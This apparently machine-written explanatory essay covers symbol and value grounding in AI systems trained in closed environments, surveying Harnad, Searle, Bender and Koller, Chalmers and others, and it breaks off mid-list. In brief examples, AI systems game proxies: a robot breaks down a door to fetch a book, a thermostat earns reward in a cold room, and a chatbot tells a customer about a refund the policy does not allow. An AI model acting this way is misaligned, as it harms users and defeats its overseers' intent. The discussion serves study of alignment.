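# Symbol grounding and value grounding in AI systems trained in closed environments

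## What grounding is, and what a closed environment leaves out

Symbol grounding is the connection between a system's symbols, whether words or states inside a program, and the things those symbols are about. Value grounding is a similar connection between what a system pursues and what people care about, rather than a stand-in for what they care about.

Both connections are in doubt for AI systems that learn in closed environments. A closed environment is a training setting that cuts off new information from the physical world, from people, or from both. Some language models learned everything they can do from text alone. Game-playing programs have reached superhuman strength without learning from human games, and some newer systems keep improving by working on problems they write themselves. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system's words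 can mean what ours mean, and whether its goals can stay tied to what people want.

### Symbols, reference and value

A symbol stands for something else. Someone who saw a dog this morning can use the word "dog" to tell a friend about it, even if the friend never sees the animal (Kennington, 2026, *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Reference is the relation between a symbol and what it is about. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both refer to Paris (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). Reference is only part of meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet a person can understand both phrases without knowing that. The philosopher Gottlob Frege used this pair in 1892 to separate what a phrase refers to from its sense, which is roughly the way it presents the thing.

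Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. Kennington asks university students what "red" means, and the question stumps them. They say that red is a color, which is true but only gives its category, or they bring up wavelengths and the cells of the eye. A small child knows none of this but can easily pick out red things, because experience with them has connected the word to what it means. It is not obvious that more words would have made that connection. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols explained only by other symbols never acquire meaning of their own, and he called this the symbol grounding problem.

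Researchers use "grounding" to mean several things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count five. A word can connect to a thing in the world (referential grounding), to stored sights and movements (sensorimotor), to other words, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried" (relational), to a conversation partner's understanding of the same word (communicative), or to entries in a database (epistemic). They argue that referential grounding is the central issue in the dispute about machines. Linking the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog doesn't explain how the word refers to dogs, because we would still need to explain what makes the picture a picture of dogs. Having a body is a separate matter. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define grounding by the consistent, causal ties between symbols and a reality outside them, and they think a program that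 acts on files and websites and observes the results could have such ties.

An example for value grounding is a university that wants good research and decides to reward the number of papers. Researchers will probably publish more, but the average quality will probably go down, according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), because they now have a reason to publish redundant or half-finished results. The paper count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for good research. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole problem of aligning AI as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, and adds that more capable systems can exploit subtler gaps. So a proxy that worked well for a weak system may fail for a strong one.

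The phrase also has a narrower technical use. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use "value grounding function" for a function that measures how well a situation or action fits a named value in one domain, such as choosing a route through a road network. The function defines what the value's label means in that domain, but it doesn't determine whether a system pursues the value.

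### Reference, coverage and caring

People who ask whether a machine "really understands" a word tend to treat three questions as one: whether the system's internal state refers to anything, whether its concept covers the same cases as ours, and whether the system cares about what the concept picks out. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. The classifier's "wolf" state was arguably about something real, since it tracked snow scenes well enough to get many photographs right. But a photograph of a wolf on grass would have exposed the difference between snow scenes and wolves.

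Humans have mismatches of this kind too. A young child watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, and insists that the tall one holds more. The child and the adult see the same glasses but apply the word "more" differently. Rane and colleagues observe that the two may struggle to agree on a fair division of the juice, even if both want to be fair. They therefore claim that shared concepts have to come before shared values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues, 2023) had already argued formally that a system that infers people's goals from their behavior can systematically infer the wrong values if it ignores differences in concepts.

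Agreement on the cases seen so far doesn't settle what a word means. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing toward a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and every further act of pointing fits all three. Thick concepts such as "cruel" are even harder to pin down because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who misses the evaluation may also misjudge which new cases count as cruel.

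A household robot described in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017) illustrates the question about caring. Sent to fetch a book from a room with a jammed door, the robot breaks the door down. Its designers add a penalty for breaking doors. The next time, it is sent for life-saving medicine, meets a jammed door and returns without it. The robot has tied "fetch" to its sensors and movements but has missed what people want when they say it. Mahoor and colleagues propose calling a robot safe if it can predict how people will judge an action, but they concede that prediction is not enough, because a robot that foresees disapproval might break the door anyway.

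There may be a human parallel. *Rational, emotional, or both*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, discusses the possibility that people high in psychopathy can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. Saying that a machine "cares" about something means that the thing itself, rather than a stand-in, guides what the machine does, whether or not the machine has feelings.

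### How these systems learn

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. It splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and estimates how probable every possible next token is. Training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. After hundreds of billions of words, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar lists of numbers. At this stage the model continues text but does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced "George W. Bush", followed by text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

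Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat. At each step, the thermostat registers the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward, which is the number that training is designed to increase. The reward is 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches the heater at random at first, but over many rounds it learns a sensible policy, meaning a rule for which action to take in which state. The reward is only a proxy for comfort, so a thermostat whose sensor hung beside a lamp could earn the full reward in a cold room.

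In self-play, a system improves by playing or working against, or with, copies of itself. The standard example is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built at the AI company DeepMind. Its neural network starts with random settings, so it knows no strategy at all. For any position the network produces two things: a probability for each legal move, written p, and a forecast v of the result. Before each move in training the program explores possible continuations, making 800 passes through the branching tree of moves with the network as its guide, and this search yields a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero moves for both sides this way until the game ends. Then the rules score the game as z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and training changes the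 network's settings θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term grows when the forecast was wrong. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those found by the search, and the last, weighted by a constant c, keeps the settings from growing too large. The adjusted network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. For chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialized chips. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program built with human expertise, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against it.

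No such rules exist for a good letter of condolence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people's judgments instead. In Lambert's account, the usual method has three steps. Trainers first teach a language model to follow instructions. Then people compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model trains on new prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers. No person needs to be involved in this last step, because the score comes from a learned imitation of human judgment. Lambert calls this imitation a proxy at best, and trainers commonly add a penalty to keep the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

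A verifier is a program that tests an output without human judgment. For example, a code executor runs a program and compares the result with the correct one, and a proof checker such as Lean checks each step of a mathematical proof. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) sketches a system that writes proofs, has Lean check them, and earns one point for each new proof of a statement in a given collection. An observer outside the system is waiting for a proof of one famous conjecture. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but it doesn't test whether the theorem was worth proving.

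### What different systems are cut off from

Schaul defines a closed system, in the strict sense, as one with no inputs or outputs. The observer who knows what the system is for is outside it, so the system can learn only from internal proxies, such as a reward function, a reward model, or a stored set of preferences. Asking people during training would break the closure. Actual systems are seldom closed in this strict sense, and they differ in what they lack.

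A model trained only on text has no perception, but it has a great deal of secondhand contact with people. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the people who wrote the training texts had already grounded their words through their senses, actions and dealings with one another, so any grounding that reaches the model comes through them.

Self-play from rules uses no human examples. AlphaZero, for instance, learned chess without images of a chessboard or records of human games. This hardly matters in chess, because the rules determine who wins. It could matter a lot for conventions, where several options are equally good but each works only if others follow it too. For example, a system can't work out which side of the road a country drives on from the physics of cars.

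Other systems, such as a language model trained on its own output, start from human data and then receive nothing more from outside. The Absolute Zero Reasoner belongs here despite its name, because Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, started with a trained language model and then let it set its own coding tasks. The worry is drift, a gradual change in what a system's words mean or what it pursues while no one outside corrects it.

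| System | Contact with the physical world | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only language model, such as GPT-3 | None directly; descriptions by people who perceived it | Their writing |
| The same kind of model after RLHF | None directly | Their writing, and their judgments of its answers |
| Vision-language model | Images | Their writing and captions |
| AlphaZero | None | The rules and set-up of the game; no human games |
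| Absolute Zero Reasoner | None directly | The text behind its starting model; no human-written training tasks after that |
| Simulated robots of Mahoor and colleagues | None; simulated bodies with simulated touch and position sensors | Live commands and yes-or-no votes from viewers of a video stream |

The robots in the last row show that the two columns can vary independently. They never touched anything, but for 31 days an online audience told them what to do and whether they had done it.

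No large system today is completely closed, because people write the rules, the simulator and the reward. AlphaZero comes about as near as any well-known system, but Silver and colleagues still list what they gave it. They supplied the complete rules, which the program used to simulate moves and score finished games. They matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board, scaled its random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and declared very long games of chess drawn. They also chose the games and trained a separate AlphaZero for each. People made all these contributions at the start, which is the only time they can make them in a strictly closed system. Schaul points out that training can use feedback to correct an agent's behavior but cannot correct the feedback itself.

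## The argument that symbols cannot get meaning from other symbols

The case against learning meaning from text alone is older than language models. In 1990 many cognitive scientists thought of the mind as a computer that manipulates symbols by rules. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad objected that a system could follow all the rules correctly while its symbols meant nothing to it.

He defines a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, with explicit rules for combining them. The rules are also strings of tokens, and they operate on the shapes of tokens without regard to what they mean. The shapes are arbitrary, in the way that the word "dog" looks nothing like a dog. People must also be able to interpret the whole system consistently, for example by reading its strings as statements about animals. A thermostat doesn't qualify because,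 although we can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it contains no written rule that anyone could take apart and recombine with others.

Harnad describes two versions of learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. In both, every definition leads to more characters that the learner can't read. He calls the first version, learning Chinese as a second language, difficult. Cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient languages, but they already spoke a language and had some idea what people write about. He considers the second version, learning Chinese as a first language, impossible, because the learner has nothing to translate the characters into and no experience to match them with. A purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position. In a footnote, he extends the claim to all of Chinese literature and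 anything else that people can put into symbols, which is a fair description of a language model's training text.

He saw grounding as a problem for explaining minds rather than for AI in general, since a machine can be useful without it. An automated dictionary, for example, can do its job without its symbols meaning anything to it.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

The standard reply in 1990 was to attach cameras and other devices to the symbol system. Harnad objected that this skips the hard part, picking out the horses from everything else a camera registers. His proposal starts from the senses and has three layers.

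The bottom layer consists of iconic representations, which are analog copies of the projections that objects cast on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. Comparing two of these copies is enough to judge how alike two animals look, but not to tell which of them is a horse, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. The second layer, categorical representations, therefore keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything one might confuse with them. Some of these feature detectors may be innate, but people learn most of them from experience, and Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism. The word "horse" then names whatever the horse detector picks out.

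Symbols come last. If a learner has detectors for "horse" and "stripes", it can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes" together, and could then recognize a zebra at first sight. The new word gets its grounding from the old ones, and a vocabulary can keep growing this way. The Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" is "striped horse", which is useless to a learner with only a dictionary but works for one who knows horses and stripes.

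### What Harnad takes from the Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle had published a related thought experiment in 1980. A program answers written questions in Chinese so well that Chinese speakers can't tell it from a person, which means that it passes the Turing test. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and carries out the program by hand. His answers are perfect and he understands none of them. Since he does everything the computer does, the computer doesn't understand Chinese either. Harnad takes from this the idea that the meaning in the answers comes from the people who read them, as it does with print in a book. The dictionary adds a point about learning. Searle's program already works perfectly, whereas the dictionary's reader is trying to acquire meaning and has nothing to acquire it from. (Kennington puts the dictionary inside the room, which blurs this difference.)

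Searle and Harnad disagree about whether the Chinese room argument applies to robots. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts Searle's argument that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad thinks the Chinese room works only against programs. A program is the same whatever runs it, so Searle can run it himself and report that he understands nothing. But a robot also needs light to strike its sensors and an arm that lifts things, so Searle could carry out its computations without becoming the robot, and he could not report from the inside whether it understands. Harnad calls a machine that matches people in conversation T2, and one that also matches them in dealing with physical things T3. He holds that only T3 would be grounded, and he leaves open whether it would feel like anything to be that machine.

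Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that Harnad's 1990 argument concerns only classical symbol systems, while Searle's criticism covers neural networks too. Being a neural network is not enough for a language model to escape Harnad's argument, because the networks in his proposal learn from sensory input. A network that receives only text has no such input from which to learn to detect horses, whatever its internal design.

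*DREAMT* (2019), a paper on conversational characters, describes Harnad as unconvinced by work on simulated robots in simulated worlds, which it traces back to 1968. His reasoning about the room suggests why. The robot and its world form one program, so Searle could work through all of it with pencil and paper, including the parts we would call seeing and lifting. On this view, a simulated body adds more symbols without grounding any of them.

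### How many words need direct grounding

If "zebra" can inherit its meaning, most other words presumably can too. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues calculated how many words a person must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions.

They turned each dictionary into a network with an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps define. Some of these arrows form circles. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", someone who knows neither word will learn neither. A grounding set contains at least one word from every circle, so a reader who knows the set can work out all the other words in the right order. To find the smallest grounding set, they first removed words that define no other word, and repeated this until there were none left to remove. The remaining words, called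 the kernel, made up about a tenth of the dictionary. They then searched the kernel for the smallest grounding set.

| Dictionary | Words, first meanings only | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The search is computationally hard, and for the two larger dictionaries several days of computing produced only near-minimal sets. Every dictionary also has a huge number of minimal sets. People tend to learn the kernel's words earlier than other words and use them more often, which fits the idea that they come first, although the differences are modest.

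The analysis behind these numbers treats a definition as an unordered collection of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, ignores grammar, and uses only the first meaning of each word. So although 373 words are enough to break the circles in a simplified Cambridge dictionary, a real learner would need more to understand the definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think it almost certainly false that people learn one such set from experience and everything else from definitions. They expect people to mix experience and verbal explanation throughout life, but insist that learning some words has to start with experience.

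Harnad argues that the learner has to acquire the categories for these thousand or so words through its own senses and actions, so he does not count a thousand more definitions or labels as progress. The small number of words could still encourage someone who wants to ground a language model. But until the model has acquired those categories, it has no indirect grounding either, because the words that define "zebra" are not grounded.

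### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Thirty years after the dictionary argument, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied a similar argument to language models. It defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. What people intend to communicate is usually about something other than language, and a model trained only on text receives the expressions without the intended meanings.

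Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, living on separate desert islands and typing messages to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it eventually learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends the kind of compliment that B used to send, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus can't give any useful advice.

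The story supports two claims, that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to and that its ignorance will eventually show. In line with the second claim, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test. GPT-2, a language model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they typed in the bear emergency.

That prediction now looks wrong. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, his December 2025 reply to Floridi and colleagues, even Harnad accepts that language models pass the verbal Turing test. Bender and Koller could correctly answer that modern models also learn from human ratings of their answers, and that the octopus argument never covered training with such extra signals. But that means the quality of a system's advice about bears no longer tells us much about whether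 it has grounding. They also argued that no amount of text would be enough, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many messages and responses. But a learner that picks up general patterns doesn't need to memorize every case.

In their second example, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub and then has to state what a new program will output. The text of a program doesn't include what happens when it runs. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state the result a piece of code should give. Bender and Koller agree that a model might learn meaning from these, but they count unit tests as partial grounding because a human developer would have to equip the model to recognize and interpret them.

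### What an ideal learner could get from form

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the question about unit tests into mathematics. Their learner can ask an all-knowing source, or oracle, whether two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ, meaning the text around them. With ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of e in that context, the oracle's answer is

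ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

After asking the oracle finitely many questions about an expression, the learner must produce a representation of it. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, must then use any two representations to determine whether their expressions have the same value in a given context. Merrill and colleagues call success at this task "emulation", and they deliberately make it a weaker requirement than reference. They say that if meaning requires picking out objects in the world, an ungrounded system lacks meaning in a direct sense, but it remains an open question whether the system can at least behave as if it had meaning.

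For some languages it can. In plain arithmetic, 2+6 has the same value wherever it appears, a property called strong transparency. To represent 2+6, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value. It does the same for 4+4 and stops at the same string, so the two expressions get identical representations. Merrill and colleagues prove that this method works for every strongly transparent language.

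Their second proof shows that variables can make emulation impossible. It uses short Python programs that print whether a number n is smaller than a number M. The value of n varies between programs, but M is fixed within each language and unknown to the learner. M can also be infinite, so that every program prints "True". Suppose the learner has checked programs up to n = 1,000 and found "True" every time. M could be infinite or 1,001, and the programs in these two languages give different results only from n = 1,001 onward. However many programs the learner checks, there will be another such pair of languages, so no method can emulate every language in the family.

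The proof depends on strict assumptions. The learner must make no errors in any context, and n has no limit. If n were limited, the learner could find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The proof also assumes that the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, whereas the meaning of "that" in English depends on what the speaker is pointing at. Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) found that trained models also became substantially worse at emulating meaning without strong transparency.

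I would not put much weight on the impossibility proof in an argument about grounding, because the obstacle there is finite evidence, and seeing the programs run doesn't remove it. A learner who ran the first thousand programs and saw "True" each time still couldn't tell the two languages apart, since that output fits both. The positive result bears more directly on Harnad's argument, because a learner can get every equality in arithmetic right without anything in its representations connecting "8" to eight apples.

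### Borrowed grounding

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, December 2025) updates the position, arguing that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it because they rely on the grounding of the people who wrote their training texts. A model can use regularities in those texts to produce true sentences about Paris, but it has learned only that people say Paris is the capital of France.

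They express this in category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. A person in a situation h can consult texts and interpret them, and also has an "experience" arrow leading directly to the world. The model's route goes from a prompt through the trained network to an output, which a human then interprets. No arrow connects the model to the world. An output is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

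meaning that every proposition a reader gets from the model is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. Anything else is a hallucination. When Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a bereavement refund that the airline's policy didn't allow, the added proposition broke the condition.

The formula is clear, but it only compares texts with other texts. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé acknowledge that a sound output can be false if the human sources contain the same mistake. A support chatbot for the payments company Klarna fails the test when it correctly answers a programming question, because Klarna's documents don't cover programming. The diagram also doesn't prove that models lack a connection to the world, since its designers decided which arrows to draw. The philosophical argument relies on a separate claim that even if a model's internal states do track things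 in the world, the tracking is parasitic on the people who wrote the texts.

They extend the claim to images and robots, arguing that a photograph is one more human-made representation and that a robot processes digital sensor data instead of experiencing the world. This argument seems to me to apply to humans too, since the eye also converts light into signals. They would need to explain why a retina connects us to the world while a camera only supplies data. They appeal to the richness of human experience and to our social practices, and concede that it is contentious whether a sufficiently sophisticated robot could be grounded.

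Harnad replied the same month. He agrees that language models have no grounding, but finds the experience arrow "a pale abstraction", because grounding requires the ability to act on things as well as receive input from them. A learner has to find out by trial and error what to do with each kind of thing. He also objects to the word "circumvent", saying that language models are cheating on the Turing test with a superhuman set of crib notes written by grounded people. A language model can still teach a person a new word, as a dictionary can, because the words in a definition need to mean something only to the person learning from it.

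This reply protects the theory but removes a source of evidence for it. In 1990 Harnad treated absurd mistakes as symptoms of missing grounding. His example was a program that describes a scene sensibly but then gets wrong whether a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. If a system with no grounding can pass the verbal test, its conversation is no longer evidence of whether it is grounded, and the argument rests on its philosophical premise.

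### Does meaning have to be intrinsic?

The premise is that a system's symbols have the relevant kind of meaning only if that meaning is intrinsic to the system and so doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. Thoughts meet this condition, unlike print in a book.

As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains Harnad's account, symbols become intrinsically meaningful through their relation to the world outside the system. "Horse" has meaning because a detector responds to horses. Symbols therefore need the right kind of connection to the world, and the dictionary argument rules out only connections that run solely from words to other words. It doesn't rule out a chain that runs from a horse to a person who saw it, then to the sentence that person wrote, and finally to a network trained on the sentence.

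Harnad excludes the chain by requiring learners to do the grounding for themselves. The best reason I can find to doubt this requirement, at least for reference, is in a footnote to his 1990 paper. It borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people introduce the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal and identify it by features that fool's gold also has. Harnad writes that even if every sample so far had been fool's gold, "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. The word would have referred to gold even though their detectors had been wrong every time. So something besides the detector must help fix what a word refers to, perhaps the word's history or the purpose people use it for, and other people can supply much of that.

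Harnad can answer that a person who has only read about Paris has still seen streets and buildings, while a text-only model has seen nothing. This difference may matter a great deal for understanding, but the dictionary and octopus examples don't show that it matters for reference. The word "Paris" in a guidebook refers to Paris even though the guidebook understands nothing. That word gets its reference from us, however. Whether a network's internal states could refer to Paris without getting their reference from us depends on what reference requires, and philosophers have competing theories of that.

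## Three accounts of how a system without senses could refer to the world

A state inside a neural network has no author, unlike the word "Paris" in a guidebook, and only a few specialists try to read it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have at least three accounts of how such a state could be about Paris in a system without eyes or hands. These accounts are based on the relations among concepts, the history of words, and what training shaped a state to do. All three conflict with Harnad's demand for sensorimotor contact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2022 poll in which about half of language-processing researchers thought that text alone could teach a model to understand language in more than a trivial way.

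### Meaning as a role among concepts

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that people learn the word "stamp" by learning how postage stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. A stamp need not be a small piece of printed paper. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone. We would still call these stamps, because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. Learning the word can't mean learning the set of all possible stamps, since nobody has considered every one. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that a card could buy a stamp.

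Conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. The equation f = m·a, for example, relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately, and people can think with it even if they have only a vague idea of what a force ultimately is. Some meaningful phrases, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role that, like color, matters for some concepts and not for others.

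A language model could learn these roles because people's concepts produced the text it learns from. Physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and Piantadosi and Hill think a model could work backwards from sentences in a similar way. They also cite a mathematical result showing that the geometry of a system with many dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of only one. That doesn't prove that text contains enough information to reconstruct human concepts, but it makes it risky to assume that it doesn't. They think that finding out which meanings a model has requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, and that a description of its training data isn't enough.

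Bender and Koller's octopus is the obvious objection. If it were shown a coconut and a rock, nothing it has learned about how people use "coconut" would help it identify the coconut, because it doesn't know what any of the related words refer to either. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus is missing part of the concept's role, the physical appearance, but has the rest. People who didn't know that water is H₂O were also missing part of a role, but "water" still meant something to them.

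That is a good reply about meaning, but it explains less about reference. People who knew no chemistry could still fetch a bucket of water, which the octopus can't do. Piantadosi and Hill add that someone whose concepts have the right relations can work out what a word refers to. A person who hears about glass stamps can do this, but they already know what paying and delivering are. If every concept has only its relations to the others, the same pattern of relations may fit more than one set of things.

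### What a pure thinker could think about

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers a more extreme case than the octopus. A pure thinker is a being that can think but has never had the capacity to sense anything, and has no mental images either. The classic example of something similar is the philosopher Avicenna's floating man, from the eleventh century. Avicenna imagined a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch, and argued that the man would still affirm his own existence. (He isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has working senses and just can't use them.)

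Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, one that can think but has no senses, is possible, though he thinks it very likely that a human born without any senses would never learn to think. We can conceive of a pure thinker without apparent contradiction, and he holds that this is enough to show it is possible unless someone finds a specific reason why it couldn't exist. One proposed reason is that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. Chalmers answers that this is plausible for "red" but not for "two", and that even if it were true of humans, it would do little to rule out other kinds of thinker. Another is that all thought depends on connections to the environment. He answers that this is true of some thoughts, such as those about water, but that this doesn't show it is true of arithmetic.

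Someone could also object that thinking has a hidden nature that science might discover. If all human thinking turned out to rely on some process that needs the senses, a pure thinker would be doing something that merely resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the word "thinking" is so closely tied to humans, and adds that a being that schminks would be on a par with one that thinks.

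A pure thinker could do arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could think "I think, therefore I am" and wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts. It could form a scientific hypothesis that some quantities q, r and s obey a certain law. But it could not fully grasp "red", and it could arguably not think about water or Barack Obama as we do. It could think only of a person with certain characteristics that it can grasp. Chalmers concludes that its thoughts about the world outside minds would be largely structural.

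A language model is less isolated than this because it receives text. Chalmers compares it to a "pure thinker/talker", which can understand and produce words but has no other senses. If such a being read that Obama was president from 2009 and that he is from Hawaii, it could plausibly begin to think about Obama himself, as people do after reading about someone in a newspaper. It would still have only a partial grasp of "red". Chalmers does not say that language models think. But the talker can think about Obama because the word "Obama" reached it through a chain of events that began partly with Obama. Structure doesn't explain this difference between his two imaginary beings, which is why the difference is important for reference.

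### Reference through the history of a word

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, build their account on such chains. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a text message with the same sentence from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. But he could not be wrong about Giuseppe Peano without having said something about him, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone.

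Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference. Suppose he has read only one sentence about Peano, the false one he repeats. His only substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel instead, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, called externalism about reference. Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet our word refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because those are the liquids that each word's use goes back to.

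Speakers can also rely on people who know more than they do. If someone who can't tell an elm from a beech points to an elm and says "this is a beech", they have said something false. Their word "beech" must therefore refer to beeches, partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts on trees.

A language model could learn from the sentence Luke read and make the same mistake. A skeptic would argue that the model has received only strings of symbols, which don't by themselves determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings have histories, and that the history of "Peano" connects the name to Peano whether or not the speaker knows that history. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, which depends on whether a model belongs to our speech community. They think a model looks much closer to Luke than to the ants because it uses language in ordinary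 ways.

The serious objection is that a speaker has to intend to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention can't be to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke means to talk about the person who proved incompleteness but ends up talking about Peano. This leaves a weaker requirement, which Luke would meet, that the speaker intend to use the name as other people do. A model could meet this requirement only if it has intentions. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably do some implicit planning when they produce language, though it is less sophisticated than people's.

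*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers the view that a model, like a library, only passes on meaning from human text. It argues that even an n-gram model, which picks each word from counts of short word sequences, produces meaningful text. But it also poses a "novel reference problem" for the library view. If a model makes up a name for something, there is no earlier human use from which the name could inherit a reference. A user who adopts the name could give it a reference from then on, but if the name referred to something before that, the model must have contributed something itself.

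Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does, and their argument concerns the words. It could show that a chatbot's "Paris" has the same status as the guidebook's and still leave open whether anything inside the network is about Paris.

### Reference through function

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to answer that question. A language model computes with vectors, lists of numbers that stand for tokens, and these seem as cut off from the world as the characters in Harnad's dictionary. They call this the vector grounding problem.

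"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five kinds of grounding and argues that only referential grounding can explain how a model's internal states could refer to the world. Epistemic grounding, for example, gave MYCIN, an early program that diagnosed blood infections, a collection of medical rules to search, but those rules are more symbols. Sensorimotor grounding isn't enough either. A hypothetical model that learned from recordings of people's sensory and motor signals would have ample sensorimotor grounding, but the paper argues that this alone wouldn't make its states refer to anything.

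Their own account comes from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts today. Some neurons in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges for the same kind of reason. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has malfunctioned, and the animal has misrepresented what is in front of it. This gives Coelho Mollo and Millière two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

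1. The state carries information about that thing, through a suitable causal connection.
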